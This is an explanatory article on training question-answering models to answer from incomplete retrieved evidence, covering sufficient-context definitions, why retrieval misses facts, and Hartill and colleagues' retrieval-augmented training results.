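# Training question-answering models to answer from incomplete retrieved evidence

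## Entailed, plausible and unsupported answers

Question answering is the task of returning a short answer, from a single word to a sentence, to a question in ordinary language. A language model can attempt this from parametric knowledge alone, which is what its weights retain from training. Many systems also retrieve passages from a large collection and include them in the model's input. Often the passages do not settle the question, and researchers disagree about what a model should be trained to do in that case.

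### How a retrieve-then-read system works

A retrieval-based question-answering system has two main parts, a retriever and an answering model. The retriever takes the question, searches a fixed collection of documents (the corpus) and returns a few passages (the context). The answering model takes the question and context as one piece of text and writes the answer. The idea is older than language models. In the doctoral thesis *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, Hartill (2024) describes a 1964 program that looked up a question's content words in an index, fetched sentences and chose the one whose grammatical structure most closely matched the question's.

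Hartill, Tan and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper of the same title, built a modern version that searches a little over 35 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. The retriever turns the question and every paragraph into vectors and picks the paragraphs whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's. Two further models score the sentences in those paragraphs, and the system adds the best material to the question and searches again, up to four rounds in all. It repeats the search to handle multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more passages. After each round, the system scores how complete the collected evidence is. The highest-scoring set becomes the context, usually six or seven fragments of paragraphs.

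The highest-scoring set can still be poor. If fewer than two sentences pass the quality threshold, the system takes the top two anyway, so the answering model always receives some text.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Here each example is a triple: a question q, a context c and a target answer a. The model assigns the target a probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time,

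P(a | q, c) = P(a₁ | q, c) × P(a₂ | q, c, a₁) × …

and training adjusts the weights to raise this product. Nothing in the formula depends on whether c supports a. If the context is about something else entirely, the update still pushes the model towards a. Abstention, which means declining to answer, needs no new machinery either, because "unanswerable" can serve as the target like any other string. Hartill and colleagues included some examples of that sort, made by removing key sentences from complete contexts.

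### One question, three kinds of context

Hartill and colleagues explain their approach with the question "Do teenagers always rebel against their parents?" Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) collected it for *CommonsenseQA 2.0* through a game. They paid players to write yes/no questions and gave them points for each one that a rival AI got wrong, with more points for using set words, in this case "always" and "teenagers". Other players then answered the questions independently as a check. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, the answer is "no". That answer rests on what people know about teenagers, and no passage comes with it.

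According to the retrieved sentence in the example, adolescents who get on well with their parents are "less likely to engage in various risk behaviours". This makes the answer "no" more likely but does not prove it. If some teenagers get on well with their parents, presumably a few of them do not rebel, and one such teenager is enough to make the answer "no". But the sentence is about risk behaviour, not rebellion, and it could be true even if every teenager rebels a little.

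A model that answers the teenagers question correctly may have weighed the evidence sentence, or it may have just reacted to the word "always" in the question. That word already suggests "no", since few claims are true of all teenagers. "Glasses always fog up", from the same dataset, also has the answer "no".

Three terms describe how an answer can stand to its context:

- An entailed answer must be true if the context is true.
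- A plausible answer is one that the context and background knowledge make likely but do not guarantee.
- An unsupported answer is any answer that the context does not establish, whether it is true or false.

A merely plausible answer is therefore also unsupported, and much of the disagreement is about such answers. Hartill and colleagues want to give models strategies for reasoning "to a plausible rather than an entailed answer". Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, warn that partial evidence "can make an unsupported answer appear plausible". The answer "no" in the teenagers case fits both descriptions.

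A context can contain full, partial or no evidence. Full evidence settles the question, while partial evidence bears on the answer without settling it. An irrelevant context provides no evidence, so it leaves the probability of every answer unchanged: P(a | q, c) = P(a | q) for each a, where P now stands for how likely an answer is to be true. The first and last contexts in this table are invented, for comparison with the real one.

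| Context for the teenagers question | Evidence | Standing of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A survey in which a third of teenagers had never rebelled against their parents | Full | Entailed |
| The sentence about adolescents who get on well with their parents | Partial | Plausible, but unsupported |
| A paragraph on the history of the school bus | None | Unsupported, though true |

Partial evidence can also be a chain of facts with one missing. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, give the example of a question about which of two films came out first, where the context names both films but gives only one release date. Such evidence varies greatly in how much it helps. If the known date is 1925, that film is probably the older one. If the question is when someone's mother died and the context gives only the mother's name, the name makes hardly any date more likely. Results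 for one kind of partial evidence may therefore not apply to another.

Some questions have answers that are only plausible even given the gold context, the passages that a dataset's makers marked as containing the information needed. Hartill and colleagues give the example "Is greed the most prevalent of the Seven Deadly Sins?"

### Testing for support

Very few answers would count as entailed under strict logic, because ordinary prose relies heavily on unstated assumptions. Researchers tend to use human judgment instead. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as attributable to a source P if a typical listener would accept "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

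One example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. A listener should accept that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the paragraph doesn't state his age. The listener has to subtract the dates and work out who "his" refers to. The teenagers sentence does worse on the same test, because "According to this sentence, teenagers do not always rebel" attributes to the source a claim about something it doesn't mention.

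Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not test whether the source is true, and treat its reliability as something to measure separately.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts that test so that it doesn't need an answer to check. Entailment takes a question Q, a context C and an answer A, and holds if A is the answer to Q given the information in C. The paper defines sufficiency using only Q and C. A context is sufficient if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. Less formally, the context has to contain everything necessary for a definitive answer.

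A context that entails the answer in the answer key is sufficient, but a sufficient context may provide a different answer. For example, two people may share a name, with the key describing one and the context the other. The context may also be false. A passage that gives the wrong birthplace for a politician is sufficient for the question of where that politician comes from, even though the answer it provides is wrong. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want a label that a system can compute in use, when nobody has supplied the correct answer.

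They also measured how much the two notions differ, using 115 question-and-context pairs labelled by humans. An entailment model given the correct answer was right for about 94% of the contexts it classed as sufficient, but it found only 73% of the sufficient ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, found 94% of them without being given the answer, with about the same precision. The set is small and deliberately hard, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is in the direction the definitions imply.

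Joren and colleagues illustrate sufficient context with the question of where Bob was born. A context containing only the statement "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient. The first context is still partial evidence because many people are born in the same place as their mother, which makes New York a better guess than it was before.

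Another of their examples shows that context can be sufficient without quite proving the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since Texas also has a Paris. Once the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they call it sufficient, because France is then "almost certain". Careful people could disagree about borderline contexts.

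In their definition, Joren and colleagues use "plausible" to mean an answer of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. Hartill and colleagues use it to mean an answer that the evidence makes likely but does not guarantee, and the definitions above follow that use. The teenagers sentence is an insufficient context because it does not provide a definitive answer. Confusing the two meanings would lead someone to classify it as sufficient, since "no" is both the right kind of answer and a likely one.

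### Unsupported does not mean wrong

A context can support a false answer, as with the wrong birthplace, or fail to support a true one. Joren and colleagues sorted, by likely cause, the cases where models answered correctly from contexts that their automatic classifier had labelled insufficient.

Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" has two possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time. In other cases, the model filled a gap from parametric knowledge. One question concerned an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and the role she had played in a television series, but the context listed actresses without their roles in the series. Sometimes a question was ambiguous and the model happened to pick the intended reading. In a few cases, the classifier or the model that graded the answers made a mistake.

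A count of correct answers alone therefore cannot show whether a model weighed partial evidence, recalled the fact or guessed. The problem is worst for yes/no questions like the one about teenagers. In CommonsenseQA 2.0 as a whole, 50.7% of the answers are "no", so a model with no relevant knowledge could get about half of them right by guessing.

### Answering, abstaining and searching again

Given the teenagers sentence, a system can answer "no", abstain with a reply such as "I don't know", or search again, perhaps for surveys of family conflict. Zhang and Sun point out that each choice can go wrong. A system that answers too soon may sound sure of something its sources don't back up, while one that goes on searching for too long spends time and queries needlessly. If it refuses without naming the missing fact, the user has nothing to act on.

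The three options have no sharp boundaries, and recent systems use rules to separate them. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), a controller searches again only if the estimated chance that one more search will make the evidence sufficient is high enough. Otherwise, it may stop and give the best answer the evidence allows. It abstains only when the evidence is inadequate and further searching seems useless, so low confidence alone is not a reason to abstain. Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a model that expresses doubt but continues to answer or search has not abstained.

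An answering model trained on fixed triples can only answer or abstain, unless the system around it searches again when it abstains. Researchers disagree about which to teach when the context is insufficient. Hartill and colleagues keep the correct answer as the target whatever their retriever returned, so that the model learns to use incomplete evidence, while Sato and colleagues make abstention the target until the context is sufficient. Joren and colleagues prefer to leave the answering model unchanged, estimate separately how likely its answer is to be right, and withhold the answer when that estimate is too low.

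## Why retrieval often returns incomplete evidence

The more common insufficient contexts are, the more it matters whether a model answers or abstains when given one. No retriever can fix a context that is incomplete because the corpus lacks the fact or the question has several readings, so better retrieval alone may not make insufficient contexts rare.

### Facts that the corpus lacks

Hartill and colleagues point out that any corpus, however large, will lack some facts. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) counted how often this happens with facts about drugs. They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database, and for each chose three diseases that it treats and three that make it unsafe to take (contraindications). A program then searched the drug's English Wikipedia article, and a set of abstracts from the medical index PubMed, for the disease's name and synonyms. The Wikipedia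 article lacked the exact disease for 84.9% of the 3,444 facts, the abstracts lacked it for 81.1%, and both lacked it for 77.5%.

They repeated the count with GloBI, a database of interactions between species, using the Wikipedia article on the species that eats, hunts or pollinates the other. The article named the other species in 3.9% of the 23,694 interactions, only its genus or family in 7.1%, and none of these in 89.1%.

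| Fact | Text searched | Number of facts | Exact answer | Only a broader category | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease that a drug treats | Wikipedia and PubMed | 1,722 | 29.0% | 19.7% | 51.3% |
| Disease that makes a drug unsafe | Wikipedia and PubMed | 1,722 | 15.9% | 6.9% | 77.2% |
| Species that another eats | Wikipedia | 8,000 | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.3% |
| Species that another preys on | Wikipedia | 8,000 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 93.4% |
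| Host of a parasite | Wikipedia | 2,389 | 12.5% | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Plant that a species pollinates | Wikipedia | 5,305 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 89.7% |

Few of the matches are accidental, because when Rayeed and colleagues searched the same articles for diseases unrelated to the drug, they found them only about 1% of the time. A more serious limitation is that they searched only one Wikipedia article per drug or species. The article on a disease may mention a drug whose own article omits the disease, and the body of a medical paper contains facts that its abstract leaves out. The counts therefore measure how often the most obvious page lacks a fact, which overstates how often the whole corpus lacks it.

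The column for broader categories covers a different problem, in which theретrieved passage is less specific than the recorded answer. A system asked what disease lovastatin treats may retrieve a passage about its use against hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), when the answer in the database is familial hyperlipidemia, one specific form. The passage is accurate and about the right drug, so retrieval has not failed. The system needs another kind of source, such as an ontology, a catalogue that arranges diseases into families. For 410 facts of this type, Rayeed and colleagues looked up the correct family in a disease ontology and got a list, typically of 14 candidates, that included the recorded answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family automatically was much harder, because a drug's article also mentions side effects and other uses. Matching names in the text produced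 a list containing the answer for only 19.8% of the facts, and letting a small language model choose the family raised this to 30.0%.

Common sense is missing from most corpora because people rarely need to write it down. One question in *CommonsenseQA*, a multiple-choice dataset, asks where along a river an upright cup would fill with water when it isn't raining. The answer is a waterfall, but an encyclopedia is unlikely to explain that. A search might, by luck, find someone's account of filling a cup at one. When Hartill and colleagues added retrieved Wikipedia passages to the dataset's questions, the accuracy of one of their models rose from 61.1% to 62.4%, and another's fell from 64.0% to 63.6%.

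### Questions written for another corpus

Dataset makers usually write questions from particular documents, so pairing the questions with a different collection, or with an earlier or later copy of the same one, loses some of the evidence. Hartill and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2020 and did not check their datasets against it. FreshQA, a dataset of questions whose answers change over time, illustrates the problem. One question asks for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, and the listed answer is *The Rings of Power*, a series from 2022, so a search of a 2020 corpus cannot find the answer.

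Even people who know the answer to a question can struggle to find all the evidence for it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to build a fixed corpus for BrowseComp, a collection of hard questions for web-browsing AI agents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for supporting web pages. For 1,005 questions, they could download every page it proposed. Human annotators then checked whether the pages covered the entire question and, if not, spent at least 20 minutes searching for more. Only 830 questions passed, mostly because the annotators could not find the missing evidence for the others.

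Far more evidence was missing when those questions were moved to a corpus not built for them. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the benchmark based on ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents. That version includes only questions with confirmed evidence for every step of the reasoning, and it has just 57. This filter probably discarded some answerable questions too, but the small number suggests that a large corpus does not guarantee coverage. Fixing any of these gaps requires adding or updating documents, because a better retriever over the same documents would only return more relevant passages that still lack the fact.

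### Questions with more than one reading

Hartill and colleagues note that retrieval will be imperfect for ambiguous questions, even if the corpus contains everything and the search method has no other faults. One example is "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?", from MuSiQue, a dataset of long questions made by joining short ones. R.E.M. and Steve Hillage both released albums called *Green*, so a retriever can return accurate passages about the wrong musician.

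Retrieved context can sometimes make up for an ambiguous question. Joren and colleagues give the example of the question "What sport does Mia play?" with a context in which Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two people and gives an answer for each. The system can then give both answers or ask which Mia the user means, since only the user knows.

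### Evidence that the search misses

To measure how often a search fails, researchers need a corpus that definitely contains the evidence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses 63 research papers as tasks and fills the corpus with those papers and everything they cite, 1,062 documents in all. If an agent misses a cited paper, it is not because the corpus lacks it.

Retrieval is especially likely to fail on multi-hop questions because they need a chain of facts, and one missing passage can break it. Hartill and colleagues tested their retrieval system on Hover, a dataset of claims that need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles, using a corpus of article introductions that matched the dataset. The system selected all the right sentences and no others for 66.7% of the two-hop claims, 45.4% of the three-hop claims and 27.5% of the four-hop claims. If every hop had succeeded independently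 at the rate implied by the two-hop result, the four-hop figure would have been about 44%. The actual figure may be lower because an early miss can also deprive the system of the name it needs for its next search.

Part of the trouble may lie in representing a query as a single vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k of them some query should score each member at least 2γ above every other document. With vectors of length 1 and dimension d, this requires

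C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and only (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ such balls can fit into the available space. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible set of 10 takes at least 52 dimensions, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Web-scale search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000.

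Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct descriptions. The best single-vector models struggled to find even 20% of the correct descriptions in their first 100 results.

However, the theorem does not explain that failure. A small version of LIMIT has only 46 documents, and 12 dimensions are enough to solve it when the vectors are optimised directly, yet models with up to 4,096 dimensions could not solve it. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, examined the same discrepancy on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the answer key to calculate a good query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, while the vectors that trained models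 produced for the same questions rarely retrieved more than 50%.

So the document vectors usually have enough capacity, and the difficulty is turning a new question into the right query vector. Extra training helped little with new questions. On BRIGHT, whose questions share few words with the documents that help answer them, one model reached 98% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task for which a small, perfect query model exists, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find anything much better than chance. It is unclear how closely real questions resemble that task.

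Other designs avoid some of these failures. A model that keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word found 99.8% of the correct documents for new LIMIT questions after training. BM25, an older method that matches words, also did almost perfectly on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by about 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents with synonyms. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrievers have blind spots for particular people, places and things, and that simple classifiers can identify these in advance. These results suggest that better retrieval can remove many of the misses, though probably no single method will be enough.

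### What repeated searching recovers

Agents that search many times can recover much of what a single query misses. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the strongest of five retrievers found only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results when given the whole question. GPT-5, using the same retriever about 22 times per question, found 79%. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports that another system's share of the gold documents for the same questions rose from 78% after the first search to 95% by the end. But finding a document does not guarantee that the agent reads it. The previews shown to the agent covered only 74% of the gold documents.

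Those high figures come from a corpus of about 100,000 documents that Chen and colleagues assembled around the questions. Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on larger collections. With the best of the three search set-ups they compared, it retrieved 94.5% of the relevant documents from the small corpus, 57.9% from about six million Wikipedia articles and 20.4% from ClimbMix. The ClimbMix figure understates how well the search worked, because many documents there repeat the same facts and the agent needs only one copy. It still answered 68.4% of the questions correctly. The Wikipedia benchmark lists fewer than two relevant articles per question, so its 57.9% is a better sign of how much agents still miss. The questions differ between the benchmarks, so corpus size may not explain the whole drop.

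More searching does not always find more evidence. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether systems can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. A retriever's first 100 results contained 70% of those papers, and agents found almost none of the rest. In *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), agents did not consistently find more of the evidence than a simple retrieve-then-read system. One possible reason is that an agent bases its next query on what it has already found, so it may keep returning to the same part of the corpus.

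Chen and colleagues also measured how much perfect retrieval would improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of their questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 35.4% with the strongest retriever. When they gave it all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5% correctly. If the corpus is complete, better retrieval could therefore prevent most errors on such questions.

### Evidence that does not fit

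A retrieval system can find the right document but leave out the passage needed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result, though the average document had more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, the cutoff removed the answer from every document that contained it. Letting GPT-4.1 open full documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

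Joren and colleagues instead varied the limit on the whole context. Raising it from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of sufficient contexts, and raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. The two results are compatible, because a longer limit helps if it restores text that the system had found and cut, but many of Joren and colleagues' contexts consisted of five or twenty short passages, which may not have reached the limit.

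Longer inputs have made this problem easier to solve than most of the others, but some questions need more text than any reasonable input limit allows. Hartill and colleagues, whose model could read only 512 tokens, give the example "How many songs have a person's name in the title?"

### How often standard datasets provide enough

Joren and colleagues used their automatic classifier to estimate how often these problems leave a context insufficient. For 452 FreshQA questions, they built contexts from web pages that the dataset's makers had listed as support, and 77.4% were sufficient. For HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset based on Wikipedia, they retrieved five passages per question, and 44% of the contexts in the development set (questions kept apart from the training data) were sufficient. The figure for 500 MuSiQue questions was 44.6%.

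The MuSiQue result is odd because no retriever was involved. Each question comes with 20 passages, which should include the ones needed to answer it. The classifier may explain some of the shortfall, since it could be less accurate on long chains of reasoning. But some gold passages also leave a step unstated. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the reader has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Training only on gold passages therefore does not ensure that every context is sufficient.

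HotpotQA also has a large gap between its training and development sets. Joren and colleagues found that over 88% of the training contexts were sufficient, twice the share in the development set. This matters because training minimises the average error over the examples it uses. If s is the share of sufficient contexts, that average is

L = s × L(sufficient) + (1 − s) × L(insufficient),

where each L on the right is the average error on contexts of that type. With s = 0.88, insufficient contexts make up 12% of the examples, whereas at the development set's rate they would make up 56%. In a sample of 2,000 questions, that is the difference between about 240 insufficient contexts and 1,120.

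A model trained on the cleaner set can do well by learning to locate the answer in the text. But in most of the contexts it receives later, the answer may be missing. Whether its developers then want it to make a good guess or to abstain, it has seen few examples of either. Joren and colleagues avoided this mismatch by taking their HotpotQA training examples from the development set. Hartill and colleagues instead ran their own retriever on the training questions, so that the model would train on the kind of context it would later receive.

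## The case for training on whatever retrieval returns

The mismatch between HotpotQA's training and development contexts is an example of the problem Hartill and colleagues set out to solve. They hold that retrieval systems usually return evidence that does not fully settle the question. On this view, a model trained only on complete contexts has been trained for the wrong task, because it is never trained to judge which answer is most likely given an incomplete and partly irrelevant context.

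Their remedy is to train the model to give the correct answer whatever the retriever returns, using retrieval-augmented training datasets (RATD). They hope the model will learn several habits from this one kind of data, including weighing partly relevant facts and ignoring useless passages. Nobody has to label which habit each example requires.

The case is strongest in the setting Hartill's thesis describes, where computers lack a reliable internet connection, as in vehicles, or handle confidential information. Such a machine can search a stored copy of Wikipedia but not the web, and it has room for only a small model, which knows little. Without any passage, the baseline model in these experiments correctly answered 5.4% of a test sample from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. A model in this setting could not rely on what it learned in training or look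 for better evidence elsewhere, and if it abstained whenever the retrieved evidence was incomplete, it would leave many questions unanswered.

The thesis adds false passages to the other causes of bad evidence, which are gaps in the corpus, ambiguous questions and failed searches. RATD treats them all the same way, keeping the correct answer as the training target even if the retrieved context supports a wrong one.

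Hartill and colleagues contrast their aim with that of Li and colleagues, who in 2022 also fine-tuned a model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant contexts. Li's group wanted the model to ignore any context that does not allow a deductively valid answer and to use its parametric knowledge instead. A model following that rule would disregard the sentence about adolescents who get on well with their parents, whereas under RATD the model should treat it as a reason to lean towards "no".

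### How a training example is made

Each RATD example starts with a question from an existing dataset. The system then runs its usual search of up to four rounds and builds a context in these steps:

1. In each round, the retriever picks 60 Wikipedia paragraphs.
2. A second model, the reranker, gives each paragraph a relevance score and each sentence in it another. It ranks the sentences by the average of the two, because a promising sentence is more likely to be real evidence if the paragraph around it is relevant.
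3. A third model reads the best sentences together, along with any kept from earlier rounds. It scores each sentence again, and gives the whole set a score for how completely it answers the question.
4. The system keeps the set from the best-scoring round, which may not be the last, since a later round sometimes makes the evidence worse.
5. It extends each chosen sentence with the one before and the one after, puts the article's title in front, and fits as many of these fragments as it can into 512 tokens.
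6. The dataset's own answer becomes the target.

The third model learned its overall score from pairs of evidence sets, one complete and one with key sentences missing or replaced, so the score estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. Hartill and colleagues use it only to choose between rounds. They do not discard examples with low scores or change the target to "unanswerable", although the score would let them do either.

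They applied the procedure to seven sets of questions. HotpotQA, Hover and MuSiQue need several facts per question, and Natural Questions usually needs one. CREAK and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (the source of the teenagers question) test common sense, and QASC contains school science questions. Neither context length was consistently better, so they trained on two versions of each set, one with the full context and one with only the four best fragments, for a total of 14 RATD datasets.

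The results from Hartill and colleagues give only a rough idea of how many of these contexts contain full, partial or no evidence, because they did not count them. After training with RATD, the model answered 8.7% of held-out Natural Questions correctly with no context, 40.9% with retrieved contexts and 58.8% when the context included the gold passage among irrelevant ones. Retrieval supplied much of the evidence needed, though far from all of it. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing would give about 50%, retrieved contexts raised the score only from 51.9% to 56.7%, so the evidence retrieved for questions like the one about teenagers was apparently weak.

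The contexts may also be more complete than those the model receives later. The retriever was trained on questions from four of the seven sets, and Wikum and colleagues' results suggest that retrievers do much better on questions they were trained on. Hartill and colleagues partly compensated by fetching 150 paragraphs per round for the test questions instead of 60.

### What the training loss rewards

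Training on incomplete evidence may look like training a model to make things up. The mathematics of the training loss gives a more precise answer. Two training examples are rarely identical, so consider a large group of examples that the model has no useful way to tell apart, and write (q, c) for the question and context they have in common. Let P(a | q, c) be the share of the group in which a is the target answer, and M(a | q, c) the probability that the model gives to a. The loss on one example is −ln M for its target, so the average over the group is

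L = −Σ P(a | q, c) ln M(a | q, c) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ M),

where the sum runs over all answers a. The first term, H(P), is the entropy of the targets. It measures how much they vary within the group, and the model cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if M equals P and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer exactly the probability that it has in the data.

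Bayes' theorem shows how that probability depends on the context:

P(a | q, c) = P(a | q) P(c | q, a) / Σ P(b | q) P(c | q, b),

where the sum runs over all answers b. P(a | q) is how likely the answer is from the question alone. P(c | q, a) is how likely the retriever is to return this context if a is the right answer.

If the context is irrelevant, it is equally likely under every answer. The factor P(c | q, a) then cancels, leaving P(a | q), so the model does best by answering as if it had read only the question. If the context could appear only when one answer is right, that answer gets a probability of 1. Partial evidence shifts the probabilities without making any answer certain. The same loss thus rewards a different response to each kind of context.

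Suppose that 60% of questions of a certain type have the answer "yes", and that the retriever is twice as likely to return a certain kind of passage when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". After reading the passage, the model should give "yes" a probability of

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 75%.

Other responses to the passage cost more on average:

| Model's probability for "yes" | What the model is doing | Average loss |
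|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ignoring both question and passage | 0.693 |
| 60% | Ignoring the passage | 0.612 |
| 75% | Weighing the passage correctly | 0.562 |
| 99% | Treating the passage as proof | 1.159 |

Treating partial evidence as proof is by far the worst of these, because a quarter of the targets are "no" and each one then adds a loss of 4.6. In this sense, training on unsupported answers rewards a probability that matches how often such evidence points to the right answer, not false certainty.

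Training only on complete contexts doesn't teach a model this, because the context always settles the answer. Two models that would give "yes" probabilities of 75% and 99% in the example above could have the same training loss, so training wouldn't favour the better one.

The derivation also supports training on contexts from the system's own retriever. The factor P(c | q, a) depends on which passages that retriever returns and when, so a model trained on gold passages with sentences deleted would learn different likelihoods. A failed search may return passages that seem irrelevant to a human reader but are still partial evidence. For example, one test question is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" If a search for a true event usually finds some trace of it, then finding nothing that connects Aristotle with laptops makes "no" more likely.

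However, the result describes the lowest possible loss, which a small model with limited data may not reach. The probabilities also reflect the training data, so if certain answers are unusually common there, the model can lower its loss by memorising them, as it did with MuSiQue.

The loss depends on the model's probabilities, but the system returns only the most probable answer. In the example, the passage raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 75%, and the system answers "yes" either way. If "yes" had started at 40%, the same passage would have raised it to 57% and changed the answer. So partial evidence improves accuracy only on questions where it changes the most probable answer. Since the system always returns an answer, a user cannot tell a 57% answer from a 99% one.

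The result also depends on which targets the dataset's makers choose. If half of the examples resembling this one had "unanswerable" as the target, the loss would be lowest when the model gave 50% to "unanswerable", 37.5% to "yes" and 12.5% to "no", and the system would abstain on the same evidence. Hartill and colleagues' training data contains both kinds of target for incomplete contexts. They made the "unanswerable" examples by removing key text from complete contexts, whereas the RATD contexts come straight from the retriever. A model can lower its loss on both by learning to recognise how a context was made. This may help to explain why their model almost never answered "unanswerable" when given retrieved contexts from IIRC, one of the test datasets.

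### The two models

To test the method, Hartill and colleagues trained two models that differ only in whether their training data includes RATD. Both are versions of BART, a language model with about 440 million parameters, which was small even by 2023 standards. The first stage of training used 33 tasks, most of them exercises with numbers, such as addition and comparing dates. The second stage added five sets of questions without contexts and 41 question-answering tasks, mostly with contexts, for a total of 79. The model with RATD also trained on the 14 RATD datasets, for a total of 93.

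Both models started the second stage from the same point and trained for another million batches of 32 examples, so the RATD model's extra datasets took the place of other examples. These datasets would have made up about a fifth of the second stage if the system had drawn evenly from the question-answering tasks. The actual share is unknown because the system drew more often from tasks on which the model was doing badly.

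The 79-task model was not trained only on complete evidence. Its data includes the "unanswerable" examples and four sets of multiple-choice science questions with passages that an earlier project had retrieved. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding much more retrieved text, from a different retriever, to a mixture that already had some.

Hartill and colleagues then tested both models on unseen datasets, which they had kept out of training. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that usually need several facts, such as the one about Aristotle. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options each. IIRC pairs an opening paragraph with questions that mostly need further articles, and DROP's questions require counts, sums and dates based on a given paragraph. ARC-DA has school science questions and is only partly unseen, because both models had trained on multiple-choice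 versions of questions from the same source.

### Results with and without RATD

The table's scores for StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The p-values come from repeatedly redrawing the test questions at random and checking how often one model beats the other.

| Dataset | Context | 79 tasks | 93 tasks, with RATD | Change | p |
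|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | None | 51.6 | 53.9 | +2.3 | 0.008 |
| StrategyQA | Retrieved | 48.4 | 58.9 | +10.5 | < 0.001 |
| StrategyQA | Retrieved, with a "yes or no" prompt | 54.9 | 58.8 | +3.9 | < 0.001 |
| StrategyQA | Gold paragraphs | 51.6 | 55.8 | +4.2 | < 0.001 |
| StrategyQA | Gold facts in summary form | 72.8 | 71.2 | −1.6 | 0.031 |
| CommonsenseQA | None | 61.1 | 64.0 | +2.9 | 0.006 |
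| CommonsenseQA | Retrieved | 62.4 | 63.6 | +1.2 | 0.155 |
| ARC-DA | Retrieved | 28.8 | 31.6 | +2.8 | 0.001 |
| ARC-DA | Gold | 56.8 | 59.1 | +2.3 | 0.013 |
| IIRC | Retrieved | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 | 0.017 |
| IIRC | Gold | 59.6 | 58.1 | −1.5 | 0.049 |
| DROP | Gold | 40.7 | 40.0 | −0.7 | 0.017 |

The RATD model scored higher with retrieved contexts on all four of these datasets that include them. Hartill and colleagues consider the small losses on some gold contexts acceptable because real systems seldom receive gold contexts. With retrieval, the RATD model scored 58.9% on StrategyQA, about the same as the 58.5% that OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, scored after seeing five examples. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 73.9%, also after seeing five examples.

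The RATD model's largest gain over the 79-task model, 10.5 points on StrategyQA with retrieved contexts, is also the most misleading, because more than half of it came from giving answers in the right form. The 79-task model scored 48.4%, which is worse than guessing, because it sometimes answered with something other than "yes" or "no". When Hartill and colleagues put "Yes or no -" in front of each question, it scored 54.9%, and the RATD model's lead shrank to 3.9 points, which is still statistically significant.

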